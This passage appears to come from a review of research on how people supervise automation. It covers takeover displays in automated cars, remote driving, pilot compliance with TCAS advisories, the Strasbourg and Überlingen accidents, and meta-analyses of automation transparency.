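*Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulator experiment with 25 drivers that used both colors. The automated car traveled at 110 km/h while the driver played Angry Birds on a tablet. It came up behind a truck, tractor or moped moving at 58 km/h, and the seat vibrated 12 seconds before a collision, when the slower vehicle was about 170 meters ahead. A group of cars was approaching from behind in the left lane at 150 km/h. In half of the takeovers they were 165 meters back, about 15 seconds away, so the driver could move left. In the other half they were 50 meters back, 4.5 seconds away, so the driver had to brake and wait.

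Each driver used four displays:

- **Baseline:** only the vibration
- **Sphere:** the vibration and a highlight around the slow vehicle
- **Carpet:** the vibration and either a wide green carpet in the left lane, if it was free, or a narrow red barrier between the lanes
- **Arrow:** the vibration and an arrow telling the driver to change lanes or brake

No display significantly changed how quickly drivers first reacted. Eriksson and colleagues had expected this, because grabbing the wheel after a warning takes little thought. Drivers made more correct decisions with the carpet or the arrow, plausibly because both gave information about the left lane that helped drivers decide whether to enter it.

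When the left lane was free, a driver's response counted as correct only if they moved into it before the other cars passed. A driver who braked, let the other cars pass and then overtook was safe but counted as a failure. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cautious drivers becoming bolder, which is good only if the green carpet is right.

The display's advice was always right in this experiment. Participants had read that the automation would work perfectly, and the green graphics disappeared when the approaching cars were two seconds away. Eriksson and colleagues recommend research on the mistakes people make when such a display gives bad advice or none. The drivers were also well prepared, with a takeover about every 110 seconds and 24 in all. With the baseline, carpet and arrow, the two situations strictly alternated, so an attentive driver could have guessed the next one.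 Because the baseline had the same alternation, it doesn't explain the carpet's advantage over the baseline. With the sphere, the situations came in a less regular order, which makes it harder to compare with the others.

Graphics on the windshield can also slow drivers' reactions. *Exploring the use of augmented reality interfaces* compared them with an ordinary display lower down, again in a simulator. With augmented reality, drivers steered better and had less workload when they had to steer immediately after taking over. But they reacted more slowly when they only needed to brake or accelerate quickly, perhaps because they spent time reading graphics they didn't need. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 15 meters in half a second.

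Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) suggest adapting the display to the situation in *Your Interface, Your Control*. They ran one simulator study with 37 people, who had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, and another with 29 people, who saw the takeover request either in their line of sight or on a tablet beside the wheel. They recommend more time and a display in the line of sight for harmless takeovers in complicated surroundings, and less time and a lower display for hazards in simple ones. That fits the slower braking with augmented reality, although these displays showed warning icons instead of paths. A car following this advice would also have to judge correctly how hazardous the situation was when its software had reached its limits.

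### Advice that may be wrong

If a driver knows how often the car's advice is right, there is a simple way to work out whether to follow it. Let p be the chance that the advice is right. The expected value of following it is

p × (value if right) + (1 − p) × (value if wrong)

Suppose the car suggests overtaking, and the driver values the time saved at +3 and a dangerous moment with an oncoming car at −10. If the advice is right 90% of the time, overtaking has an expected value of 2.7 − 1.0 = 1.7, so the driver should overtake. If the advice is right 70% of the time, the expected value is 2.1 − 3.0 = −0.9, so the driver should not. The driver breaks even when the advice is right about 77% of the time.

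Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, tested whether drivers decide in roughly this way. First, 315 people rated the gains and losses from choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. Two simulator experiments with 54 people each then varied the accuracy of the car's spoken suggestions and the time available. With more than about 3.5 seconds, drivers made choices close to the best ones according to the ratings. With less time, they defaulted to simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding the other car, whatever the system advised.

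"Best" here means best by people's own valuations, so someone who underestimates a danger can score well and still crash. The effect of time matters more for display design. If drivers ignore suggestions that arrive late, a late green carpet may have little effect, whether it is right or wrong. This may not apply to carpets, because a driver can take in a green lane faster than a spoken suggestion and may follow it before thinking about how reliable it is.

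### Showing how sure the car is

A car that can estimate its own reliability could prepare drivers before they have to take over. The 2023 paper by Colley and colleagues summarizes two earlier experiments with such estimates. In one, by Beller and others, a simple humanlike symbol appeared when the system reached its limits. Drivers who saw it took over with more time left before a collision and reported higher trust. In the other, by Helldin and others, bars showed how certain the car was. Drivers again took over sooner but trusted the car less.

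Drivers behaved better with either display, but the symbol raised their trust and the bars lowered it. A manufacturer that chose displays by their effect on trust would have kept the symbol and rejected the bars, even though both helped. Drivers may not have understood the uncertainty they were shown. Either display could have worked as an early alarm, and a beep at the same moment might have done as well.

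Uncertainty displays take up drivers' attention. Jansen and colleagues report that in a study by Peintner and others, bars and percentages lengthened interactions and lowered trust compared with no uncertainty display. Kunze and others argued against putting uncertainty information in the instrument cluster, because reading it there could add to drivers' workload. They instead used a vibrating seat and a strip of light at the edge of the driver's vision, which let drivers keep their eyes on the road.

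Designers can also draw the uncertainty into the projected path, as forecasters do with a hurricane's cone. Before their experiment with the real drive, Colley and colleagues showed 280 people a simulated drive. The predicted paths were single lines, double lines or widening cones. Some turned from blue to red with distance, some faded out, and others did both or neither. A further group saw no paths.

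According to the paper's abstract, color conveyed uncertainty best, but the results support this only weakly. No version differed significantly from the others, or from having no paths, in trust or workload. Fading lines lowered people's understanding, which was a reason to avoid them, and the researchers chose color partly because earlier studies had used it. People reported understanding the situation better with a single line than with a double one, which one participant thought could be mistaken for headlights.

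The color in this simulation carried very little information. It was always blue near the vehicle and red at the far end, regardless of traffic, so people could learn from it only that the distant future is less certain than the near future. A supervisor would learn more from a path that turned red early because the car couldn't determine whether a van ahead was parked. Workload was low with every version, at between 3 and 4 out of 20, but watching a two-minute video takes little effort. The result can't be used to estimate how much the colors would add to the workload of a driver who also has to watch the road.

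Sometimes a gradual color is also the wrong way to show a prediction. In the later experiment, the software produced six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds and gave each a probability, but the display drew only the most likely one, to avoid clutter. If another car is 55% likely to go straight on and 45% likely to turn across the road, a single line leaves out the turn, which matters most. This is the same problem as with the aircraft that would either level off or fly on, but a driver has much less time to resolve it.

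### Steering by a delayed picture

When an automated car gets stuck, someone in a control room can drive it over a mobile network. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 meters every second. If the video takes 200 milliseconds to arrive and the operator's commands take another 100 to get back, the car is already 2.8 meters beyond the place shown in the picture when the operator sees it. It will be 4.2 meters beyond that place, roughly the length of the car, when the steering takes effect. An operator who forgets this will turn too late, see no response at first, turn further and then have to steer back.

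A predictive display corrects the view in four steps:

1. The car sends each video image with the time, its speed and its direction.
2. The operator's computer works out how old the image is, and when the next command will reach the car.
3. It simulates the car's motion up to that moment, including commands that the operator has sent but can't yet see the car obey.
4. It draws an outline of the car at the predicted position, or shifts and enlarges the picture to show what the camera would see from there.

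This works like the submarine predictor, but with a horizon of a fraction of a second. Over so short a time, crude assumptions predict the car's position well. If the car begins braking hard, at 5 meters per second squared, a prediction that assumes constant speed is wrong by only 23 centimeters after 300 milliseconds. Turning affects the view more. A car turning at 10 degrees per second rotates 3 degrees in that time, which puts an object 30 meters ahead about 1.6 meters to one side of where the old picture shows it.

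The rest of the scene is harder to correct. An oncoming car at 50 km/h has also moved 4.2 meters, so the gap between the two cars is 8.3 meters shorter than it looks. Shifting the image can't add a pedestrian who stepped off the curb after the camera took it. If the picture looks polished, the operator could forget that such things may be missing.

Delays also vary. If the display corrects for 300 milliseconds and the true delay has risen to 500, the outline is 2.8 meters too far back. Accurate time stamps let the computer detect that images are arriving late, but it can only estimate how long the next command will take. A convincing but misplaced outline may be worse than a picture that the operator knows is old. A test should therefore include both constant delay and sudden changes in delay. It should also measure path error, speed and workload together, because an operator who relies on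 the outline may drive faster and lose the gain in accuracy.

### Approving a path and letting the car drive it

Trajectory guidance avoids most of this problem because the operator does not steer. *Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) describes a version in which the operator clicks points on a screen with a mouse. The software joins them into a smooth curve and calculates a speed for every part of it. After the car checks that it can follow the path safely, the operator looks at the scene again and approves the path. The car then drives it using its own sensors and controls, while the operator watches and can stop the car at any time.

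A 300-millisecond delay no longer makes the car weave, since the steering corrections don't cross the network. But the line on the screen now shows the planned path instead of a projected one, and it doesn't change if a pedestrian walks onto that path.

Majstorovic and colleagues tried both methods on a test track in Germany with a real driverless taxi carrying passengers. One experienced operator guided it around a construction site seven times with a steering wheel and pedals, then seven times by clicking points.

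| Average of seven runs | Steering wheel and pedals | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | 21.4 seconds |
| Driving | 56.7 seconds | 51.2 seconds |
| Total | 56.7 seconds | 72.6 seconds |
| Speed | 4.09 km/h | 4.32 km/h |

Trajectory guidance took 28% longer overall, excluding the 35.7 seconds that the car needed to hand over control with either method. Including that time, the difference is about 17%, which a waiting passenger might hardly notice.

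The planned paths stayed further from obstacles than the hand-steered ones. Majstorovic and colleagues attribute this to the operator having to plan ahead with a limited view of the far end of the site. The extra clearance is welcome next to a construction site, but it came from the operator's uncertainty and made the route longer. The hand-steered paths were smoother, but the car held a steadier speed when it drove itself.

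Only one operator took part, so these figures show that the method works but give little evidence of how others would perform. The order also favored trajectory guidance, because the operator had already driven past the site seven times. Majstorovic and colleagues call the event a proof of concept. They didn't measure workload, although reducing it is one of the main reasons for the method, and they left moving traffic for later tests.

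The speed was too low to show the main advantage of trajectory guidance. At 5 km/h, a car travels only 42 centimeters during a 300-millisecond delay, so an operator with a steering wheel can cope fairly easily. Trajectory guidance would probably compare better on a slow or unstable network.

The operator's emergency stop would be less useful at higher speeds. In tests, the car began its stopping maneuver about 70 milliseconds after the operator pressed the button, but the operator takes far longer to react. With a one-second reaction time and 300 milliseconds of delay, a car at 50 km/h travels 18 meters before it starts to brake, compared with 1.8 meters at 5 km/h. The car can also stop itself if it loses the connection or detects a risk of collision, and on a faster road it would have to rely on these automatic stops.

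### Feeling what the automation is doing

All of these displays compete for the supervisor's visual attention. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tried touch instead in *Embodied Supervision*. A driver who turns the wheel knows about the turn before the car responds, but a supervisor sees only the result. A control that moves with the automation's commands should give the same early notice to a supervisor whose hand rests on it.

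The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the automation is steering a cursor toward a target, and the speed it commands is proportional to the distance remaining:

command = K × (target − cursor)

A supervisor who knows the command can turn this around to find the target:

target = cursor + command/K

If K is 4 per second, the cursor is at 10 centimeters, and the commanded speed is 8 centimeters per second to the right, then the target must be at about 12 centimeters. Without the command, the best guess for the target is the cursor's current position. In a simulation that allowed for a reaction delay, knowing the command reduced the typical error by about 30%.

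Ten people then tried it in the laboratory. An experimenter stood in for the automation and used a joystick to keep a cursor on one of three moving targets, switching between them. Participants pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. They did this under three conditions: watching only the screen, also seeing a joystick that copied the experimenter's movements, and resting a hand on that joystick.

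| Information about the command | Right target, share of the time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Seeing the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Feeling the joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between feeling and seeing the joystick, so the experiment doesn't establish that touch is better than no information about the command. In the touch condition, the linked joysticks were heavier to move and the experimenter followed the targets less accurately, which made the participants' task harder. Gilbert and colleagues expect stronger results once a motor replaces the experimenter.

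The visual version was a weak comparison because participants had to look away from the targets to see the joystick, and some found it distracting or ignored it. An arrow on the cursor showing the commanded speed would have been fairer. Participants also said that touch made them more confident, which is helpful only if their accuracy rises too.

Touch gives much less advance notice than a drawn path. The joystick conveys the automation's current command, which helps with the next second or so. In a car, a driver holding the wheel could feel it turn and notice an unwanted swerve slightly before the car moves, without looking at a display. The driver would not learn this way that the car was going to turn left at the next junction, and a driver with both hands on a tablet would not feel the wheel at all.

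## Records from service and accident investigations

Crews on ordinary flights, unlike participants in an experiment, aren't expecting a test, so records of those flights show how people use a display when nothing has prepared them. The records also reveal problems that few researchers would think to simulate. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, checked two weeks of European radar data from 122,068 airline flights. On 696 of them, the collision-avoidance system TCAS spent at least five minutes at cruising or intermediate altitudes in a mode that warns of traffic but never gives resolution advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The mistake is easy to miss because other aircraft still appear on the screen in this mode.

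Service records rarely provide a fair comparison of displays. Aircraft with a newer display often also have a newer autopilot and more warning systems, and their crews may have had different training. The effect of a display is even harder to isolate in an accident, because several things usually go wrong on the same flight and investigators can't repeat it with a different instrument. Flight recorders show what the aircraft did, but investigators often have to infer what the pilots believed.

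### How pilots respond to advisories

Resolution advisories leave better records than most displays because the aircraft's transponder reports them to radar stations on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski searched a year of data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and scored the pilots' responses in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the required speed. The adjusted method allows for the standard reaction time and acceleration, so a maneuver that is on schedule but unfinished still counts.

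These are the results for the two main kinds of advisory, combining climbs with descents and both directions of leveling off:

| Advisory and method | Followed | Too weak | No response | Wrong way | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend, strict | 24% | 61% | Not separated | 12% | 3% |
| Climb or descend, adjusted | 31% | 39% | 23% | 3% | 3% |
| Level off, strict | 43% | 11% | Not separated | 42% | 5% |
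| Level off, adjusted | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0.1% | 5% |

The strict method's figure of two pilots in five disobeying "Level off" is almost certainly too high. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the advisory comes, a pilot who responds exactly as the designers of TCAS assume will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. The strict method can count this as going the wrong way. The adjusted method counts a response as wrong only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction, which happened in one of 759 cases.

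Fewer than a third of pilots followed "Climb" and "Descend" advisories by either method, which makes the poor response to them much harder to explain away. Crews in level flight did worst. Of the 38 such crews covered by the adjusted method, 24 made no measurable response within eight seconds and only two responded fully. When the aircraft was already climbing or descending in the required direction, 38% of crews responded fully. Crews in level flight may find it harder to believe that anything is wrong, but radar data can't show what they were thinking.

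By the strict method, pilots followed only four of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet, so poor compliance can't be due only to pilots seeing the other aircraft and judging that it will miss them. Some pilots do ignore advisories for this reason, and it is a common explanation for poor compliance at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly.

Weak responses to TCAS advisories seem to leave less vertical separation between aircraft. In close encounters where TCAS advised a descent, the average vertical separation was 407 feet when the pilot followed the advisory (four cases), 295 feet when the response was too weak (twelve cases) and 60 feet when the pilot went the wrong way (two cases). The samples are small, and the encounters may have differed in other ways.

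Pilots' own reports suggest better compliance than the radar results do. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered five years ending in 2017, about 15% of the pilots who had received an advisory had been in an event where the crew didn't follow one as commanded. This counts pilots rather than advisories, so it isn't directly comparable with the radar results. Still, the gap suggests that many pilots who respond too weakly think they have complied.

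None of this measures the effect of the colored scale. Michalski and Drozdowski grouped the results by aircraft type, not by how the cockpit displays an advisory, and radar can't show whether a pilot used the colors or only heard the voice. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes a simulator study in which changing the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, but training improved it.

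### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

The old call "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" did not say which way to maneuver, so pilots had to read the direction from the display. It could mean reducing a climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or zero feet per minute. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), this call accounted for nearly two thirds of advisories in Europe, and some crews with vertical-speed displays maneuvered in the wrong direction. IFALPA, an international federation of pilots' associations, reports as many as 23 incorrect responses a year. The colors on the display showed the correct response, but evidently some pilots acted before reading them properly, or misread them.

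The SIRE+ Project's *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (2007) assessed a plan to replace the four advisories with a single "Level off". MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) explains that the change altered the display and the logic behind it as well as the wording, so a fall in errors afterwards couldn't be credited to the wording alone.

Comparing the 23 mistakes a year with the single wrong-way response to "Level off" in the later radar data supports the new wording but doesn't show how much it helped. The earlier figure combines recorded and reported events, and the two studies scored responses differently.

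The new wording also led to a different mistake. EUROCONTROL's ACAS Bulletin describes pilots who were climbing when they heard "Level off" and went on to descend, sometimes fast enough to risk a conflict with a third aircraft. In the radar study, about one response in eight was too strong 12 seconds into the longer level-off advisories. "Level off" makes the direction clear, but the pilot still has to stop at zero vertical speed, which the scale should make easier.

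### When the autopilot flies the advisory

On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can now respond by itself. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes the sequence:

1. A traffic advisory arms the new autopilot mode.
2. A resolution advisory engages it, and the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green area.
3. Once the conflict is over, the aircraft returns toward its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

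The pilot becomes a supervisor who checks that the vertical speed reaches the green part of the colored scale. If it doesn't, or if the mode fails to engage, the pilot has to take over and fly the advisory by hand. The scale is the same as before, but the pilot now uses it to catch a failure rather than as a target.

Airbus analyzed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. This shows that pilots are willing to let the autopilot respond. Airbus doesn't give compliance rates with and without the automatic response, so the analysis doesn't show how much it improves compliance. It also doesn't show how often pilots notice when the automatic response goes wrong.

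The radar data can't show how the automatic function affects whether advisories are followed. By the adjusted method, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of advisories and crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Airbus says that only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function switched on, and Michalski and Drozdowski didn't separate those aircraft from the rest.

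In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator study, automatic responses increased full compliance but did much worse when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. One possible reason is that pilots intervened when they saw the autopilot taking them toward the traffic, and distrusting a correct maneuver in this way can do as much harm as failing to notice a bad one.

Another Airbus function is designed to prevent advisories. If a traffic advisory comes when the aircraft is about to level off, the autopilot slows the climb or descent early. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but the function will make compliance figures harder to interpret. If it eliminated nine tenths of level-off advisories and pilots responded to each kind of advisory as before, the share they followed would fall from 55% to 38% by the adjusted method, because most of the remaining advisories would be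 climbs and descents, which pilots follow less often. A comparison of the years before and after therefore needs to treat each kind of advisory separately.

Flight recorder data could allow a better comparison because it can show whether the autopilot was on. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the adjusted scoring method to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025. If airlines also recorded whether a pilot or the autopilot flew the response to each advisory, they could compare manual and automatic responses on the same type of aircraft.

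### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. Nine people survived. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) is the main source on the accident. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the published approach's rate of about 800. At that rate, it would be about 1,250 feet below the published descent path after 30 seconds.

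The best-known explanation is that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "33" while the autopilot was set to hold a vertical speed. The encyclopedia article *Air Inter Flight 148* presents this as fact, but the Commission of Investigation called confusion between the two modes only probable. It established the rate of descent and thought it "almost certain" that the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. It couldn't rule out a fault in the button that switches between the modes, or a corrupted value passing from the control panel to the autopilot, though it considered the second very unlikely.

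The crew's failure to notice the steep descent is more certain, because every other explanation the investigators considered also depends on it. They were flying at night with no outside visibility, and the aircraft was left of its approach track, which gave them a reason to concentrate on the map. Neither pilot had much experience on the A320. The captain had 162 hours and the copilot 61. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system.

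The Commission of Investigation thought the cockpit had made the mistake easier to make and harder to catch. It recommended an unambiguous readout on the control panel, and repeating the chosen vertical speed or angle on the main flight display, where pilots could compare it with what the aircraft was doing. It also noted that the map showed crews their horizontal position clearly but nothing similar showed the vertical profile, and asked for a study of displays that would include the profile and high ground.

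The investigators deliberately made recommendations that went beyond the demonstrable causes, so that request does not mean they found that a vertical situation display would have saved the aircraft. Such a display would still have made the error conspicuous. At a ground speed of 140 knots, 800 feet per minute is a descent of a little over three degrees and 3,300 feet per minute is about 13 degrees, so the projected path would have pointed far below the planned one. But the crew already had an altimeter and a vertical-speed scale showing that something was badly wrong, and they would have had to look at the new display as well.

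Even a clear improvement to the panel would be difficult to evaluate from later accidents, because within a month of the crash the French aviation authority was warning A320 operators about confusing the two modes. Crews who knew about the problem would have been less likely to make the mistake, whatever the panel looked like.

### Überlingen, 2002

Ten years later, two aircraft collided over southern Germany although both had working TCAS equipment. One was a Tupolev 154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

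| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 seconds | A controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 seconds | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

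The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller was handling two workstations alone and didn't know what advisories TCAS had issued to either crew.

The TCAS guidance was correct, and the BFU found no sign of a malfunction. According to the Tupolev's operating manual, a climb advisory marked every descent rate on the vertical-speed scale in red, yet the aircraft descended at up to about 2,400 feet per minute. A copilot who had no official duties on the flight said the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

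The Boeing descended about 1,100 feet before the collision. By a rough calculation, if the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below it, even allowing for a gentler descent without the TCAS instruction to descend faster.

The BFU established that the crew descended against the TCAS advisory to climb, but not why the instructor chose to. It suggested that the instructor may have trusted controllers, had doubts about following TCAS against a controller's instruction, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advisory. The investigators assumed, but couldn't prove, that the crew would have climbed if the controller hadn't spoken first.

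The crew's manuals would have done little to settle the conflict. One passage prohibited maneuvers against an advisory, while another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when there was no contact with a controller. The pilots had studied TCAS in theory but never practiced advisories in a simulator. The BFU listed unclear and contradictory rules among the causes, along with the air traffic control company's failure to keep enough controllers on duty at night.

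A display showing that the Boeing was about to descend might have helped by giving the Tupolev crew a reason to climb. In the MIT traffic experiments, pilots acted on warnings sooner when they could see what the other aircraft was going to do. But more information on the screen may not be enough once a crew has decided whom to believe. About half a minute before the collision, the Tupolev's navigator said that the other aircraft would pass beneath them, and the crew kept descending.

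The BFU's recommendations therefore mostly concerned authority and communication. It recommended that pilots follow an advisory even if a controller contradicts it, and that aircraft automatically send their advisories to controllers.

### The study behind NASA's displays

NASA's work on projected paths and safety limits also began with accident investigations. *CAST Safety Enhancement Research on Airplane State Awareness and Prediction Technologies* (Schuet and Young, 2017) explains that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team commissioned a study of accidents and incidents involving loss of control in flight, the leading cause of fatal aircraft accidents. The study found that crews were increasingly losing track of what the aircraft was doing. The resulting recommendations included displays of the aircraft's present and predicted energy.

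Reviews of flights that went wrong give good reason to develop and test the displays, but they are weaker evidence that the displays will prevent accidents. They can show that crews misunderstood the aircraft's energy, but not how often other crews made the same mistake and recovered, or whether the crews that crashed would have looked at a new symbol. Many of the pilots who tried NASA's green line in a simulator forgot about it when they got busy, and crews losing control of an aircraft are even busier.

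### Comparing vehicles with and without the displays

None of these service records or accident reports isolates the effect of a projected path or a colored vertical-speed scale on safety. The effect of a vertical situation display seems easier to study, because the display has been an option on the Boeing 737 since 2003 and researchers could in principle compare 737s with and without it. But airlines that pay for optional safety equipment may also train their crews better, so the fairest comparison would be within one airline that assigned the same crews to both kinds of aircraft.

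Accidents are too rare to be a practical measure of a display's effect on safety. Suppose one flight in five million without the display ended in an accident that the display might prevent, and the display halved this risk. Researchers would need roughly 230 million flights each with and without the display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year.

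Flight data on less serious problems would give an answer much sooner. If 3% of approaches were too fast, too high or otherwise unstable, and the display halved that share, about 1,500 approaches with it and 1,500 without it would be enough to detect the difference. A drop in unstable approaches would show a change in what crews do on ordinary flights, which questionnaires can't measure, but it wouldn't prove that accidents would also fall.

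For automated cars, a simple comparison of crash rates would be even less informative. Cars that display their planned path may also have better sensors, newer driving software and different kinds of owners from cars that don't. A software update can also change the display and the steering at the same time. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by giving all its cars identical driving software and hiding the path in a randomly chosen half of them. It could then compare how early drivers step in before the car makes a mistake, how often they step in when nothing is wrong, and how long they look at the screen instead of the road.

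## Surveys and reviews of many studies

Automation surprises pilots far more often than it causes accidents, so researchers can study these surprises by surveying pilots. For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who averaged about three surprises a year each. In fewer than 10% of cases, the aircraft ended up in an undesired state. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* reports a rate of about two mode confusions a year, based on a questionnaire that 145 pilots answered. Less experienced pilots were more likely to have them.

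Three surprises a year per pilot is often enough to test whether a display reduces them. If surprises came at random and equally often to every pilot, and a display halved the rate, following 16 pilots with the display and 16 without it for a year would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, researchers would need more pilots, because some have more surprises than others. They would also count only the surprises that pilots noticed, so a display that revealed mode changes pilots used to miss could raise the count while making flights safer.

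Pilots can also notice that automation has done something unexpected without understanding why. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five such events. Depending on the event, 19% to 86% of the answers were complete and correct.

Another survey, published by Flight Safety Foundation (2010), asked 276 pilots at one US airline how often they deliberately check the automation's mode. After a controller changed the route, 62% said that at least 86% of the time they checked whether the autopilot was following the new one. After an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, only 20% said they checked the mode that often, and 38% said they did so no more than 45% of the time. These are pilots' own estimates, so they may check less often than they reported.

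### What pilots and drivers ask for

IFALPA argues in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) that pilots need to know at all times the status of every system that affects the flight path, and how to react to it. That is a reasonable demand from the people responsible, but it isn't evidence about any particular display.

Alomar and Shafqat (2026), in *Enhancing Safety and Workload Management in eVTOL Cockpits*, asked 50 aviation professionals what a single pilot would need in an electric air taxi. They recruited pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and interviewed four experts. Respondents strongly preferred head-up displays and physical controls for busy moments, which let pilots keep their eyes outside. Alomar and Shafqat call their results exploratory. Their paper lists expected benefits,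 such as a 50% improvement in urban navigation from head-worn displays, but the survey measured none of them.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* summarizes a study in which a miniature picture of the car's surroundings, or a simulated character, could increase trust, though participants disagreed about whether they needed such a display. In another study, explaining the car's future path on the windshield or with strips of light improved the experience, but adding explanations in a phone app didn't improve it further. Participants in both studies had just seen a prototype, and drivers who have used one for a year may want different things.

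Survey requests for more information are weak evidence that the information would improve supervision, because surveys seldom make people choose what to remove from the screen in exchange. Pilots could also neglect a new display. The mode is already on the main flight display, but many pilots in the airline survey admit that they often don't check it after an interruption.

Letting operators choose how much an automated system shows them doesn't seem to solve this. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators used the system's advice no more accurately when they could choose than when the setting was fixed.

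Stated trust in automation is also a poor guide to whether people will use it. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that trust questionnaires were not enough to predict when aviators would use automation, and that workload and the kind of task mattered more. According to slides published by the National Academies, people do a task themselves if they enjoy it, even when they trust the machine, and they use a machine they distrust if they are overloaded or a manager requires it.

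### Does transparency help on average?

Automation transparency means showing people what a system plans to do, why, or what it expects to happen, for example by displaying its projected path. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, and the review became part of van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. They found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a system's proposals, or supervised the system and could intervene.

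The experiments also included monitoring-only tasks, but the review's favorable conclusion doesn't extend to those, which is a significant gap for anyone designing a cockpit display. The review describes the direction of the results but doesn't calculate an average effect.

Sargent, Walter and Wickens (2023) calculated average effects in an analysis of 81 studies. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) gives their main results. The effects are presumably in standard deviations, the usual unit, where 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

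| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine work | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Supervisors matter most when the automation fails. In those cases, errors fell less than half as much as in routine work, and dependence on the automation rose about four times as much. These two figures may come from different experiments, since it is odd that people depended more on failing automation and still made fewer errors.

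Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. Rajabiyazdi found 46 suitable experiments and grouped them by how many kinds of information the display added, to avoid averaging displays that had little in common. One of the resulting analyses pooled ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average (Rajabiyazdi, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*). Ten small studies can miss a moderate effect, so this result does not prove that transparency has no effect.

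The two analyses differ partly because they pooled different experiments. But even a clear average benefit wouldn't mean that the next display will help. If the true effect varies from one display to another, the likely range for a new one is

average ± t × √(τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the true effects vary, s is the uncertainty in the average, and t is about 2.3 for ten studies. Suppose the average is 0.4, s is 0.15 and τ is 0.5. The average is then almost certainly above zero, somewhere around 0.1 to 0.7. But the effect of a new display could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.6, so a designer who read all the evidence correctly could still add a display that makes performance worse.

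Some displays have not helped, or have done harm. Amanda Bond and co-authors tested three levels of transparency in a simulated fishing task. Neither performance nor situation awareness changed, and participants became overwhelmed as the display showed more. Rajabiyazdi gave 24 chemical-engineering students a system that judged the condition of hydraulic parts, and found no evidence that showing the system's reasons improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on it. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary of the nuclear-plant simulator research behind *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), trust became better calibrated, but performance was worst when more capable automation disclosed more. Short reports that even van de Merwe's generally favorable review found that more transparency did not necessarily improve performance.

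More transparency does not always help. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people who have to accept or reject a system's advice usually do so more accurately when they can see what the advice is based on.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

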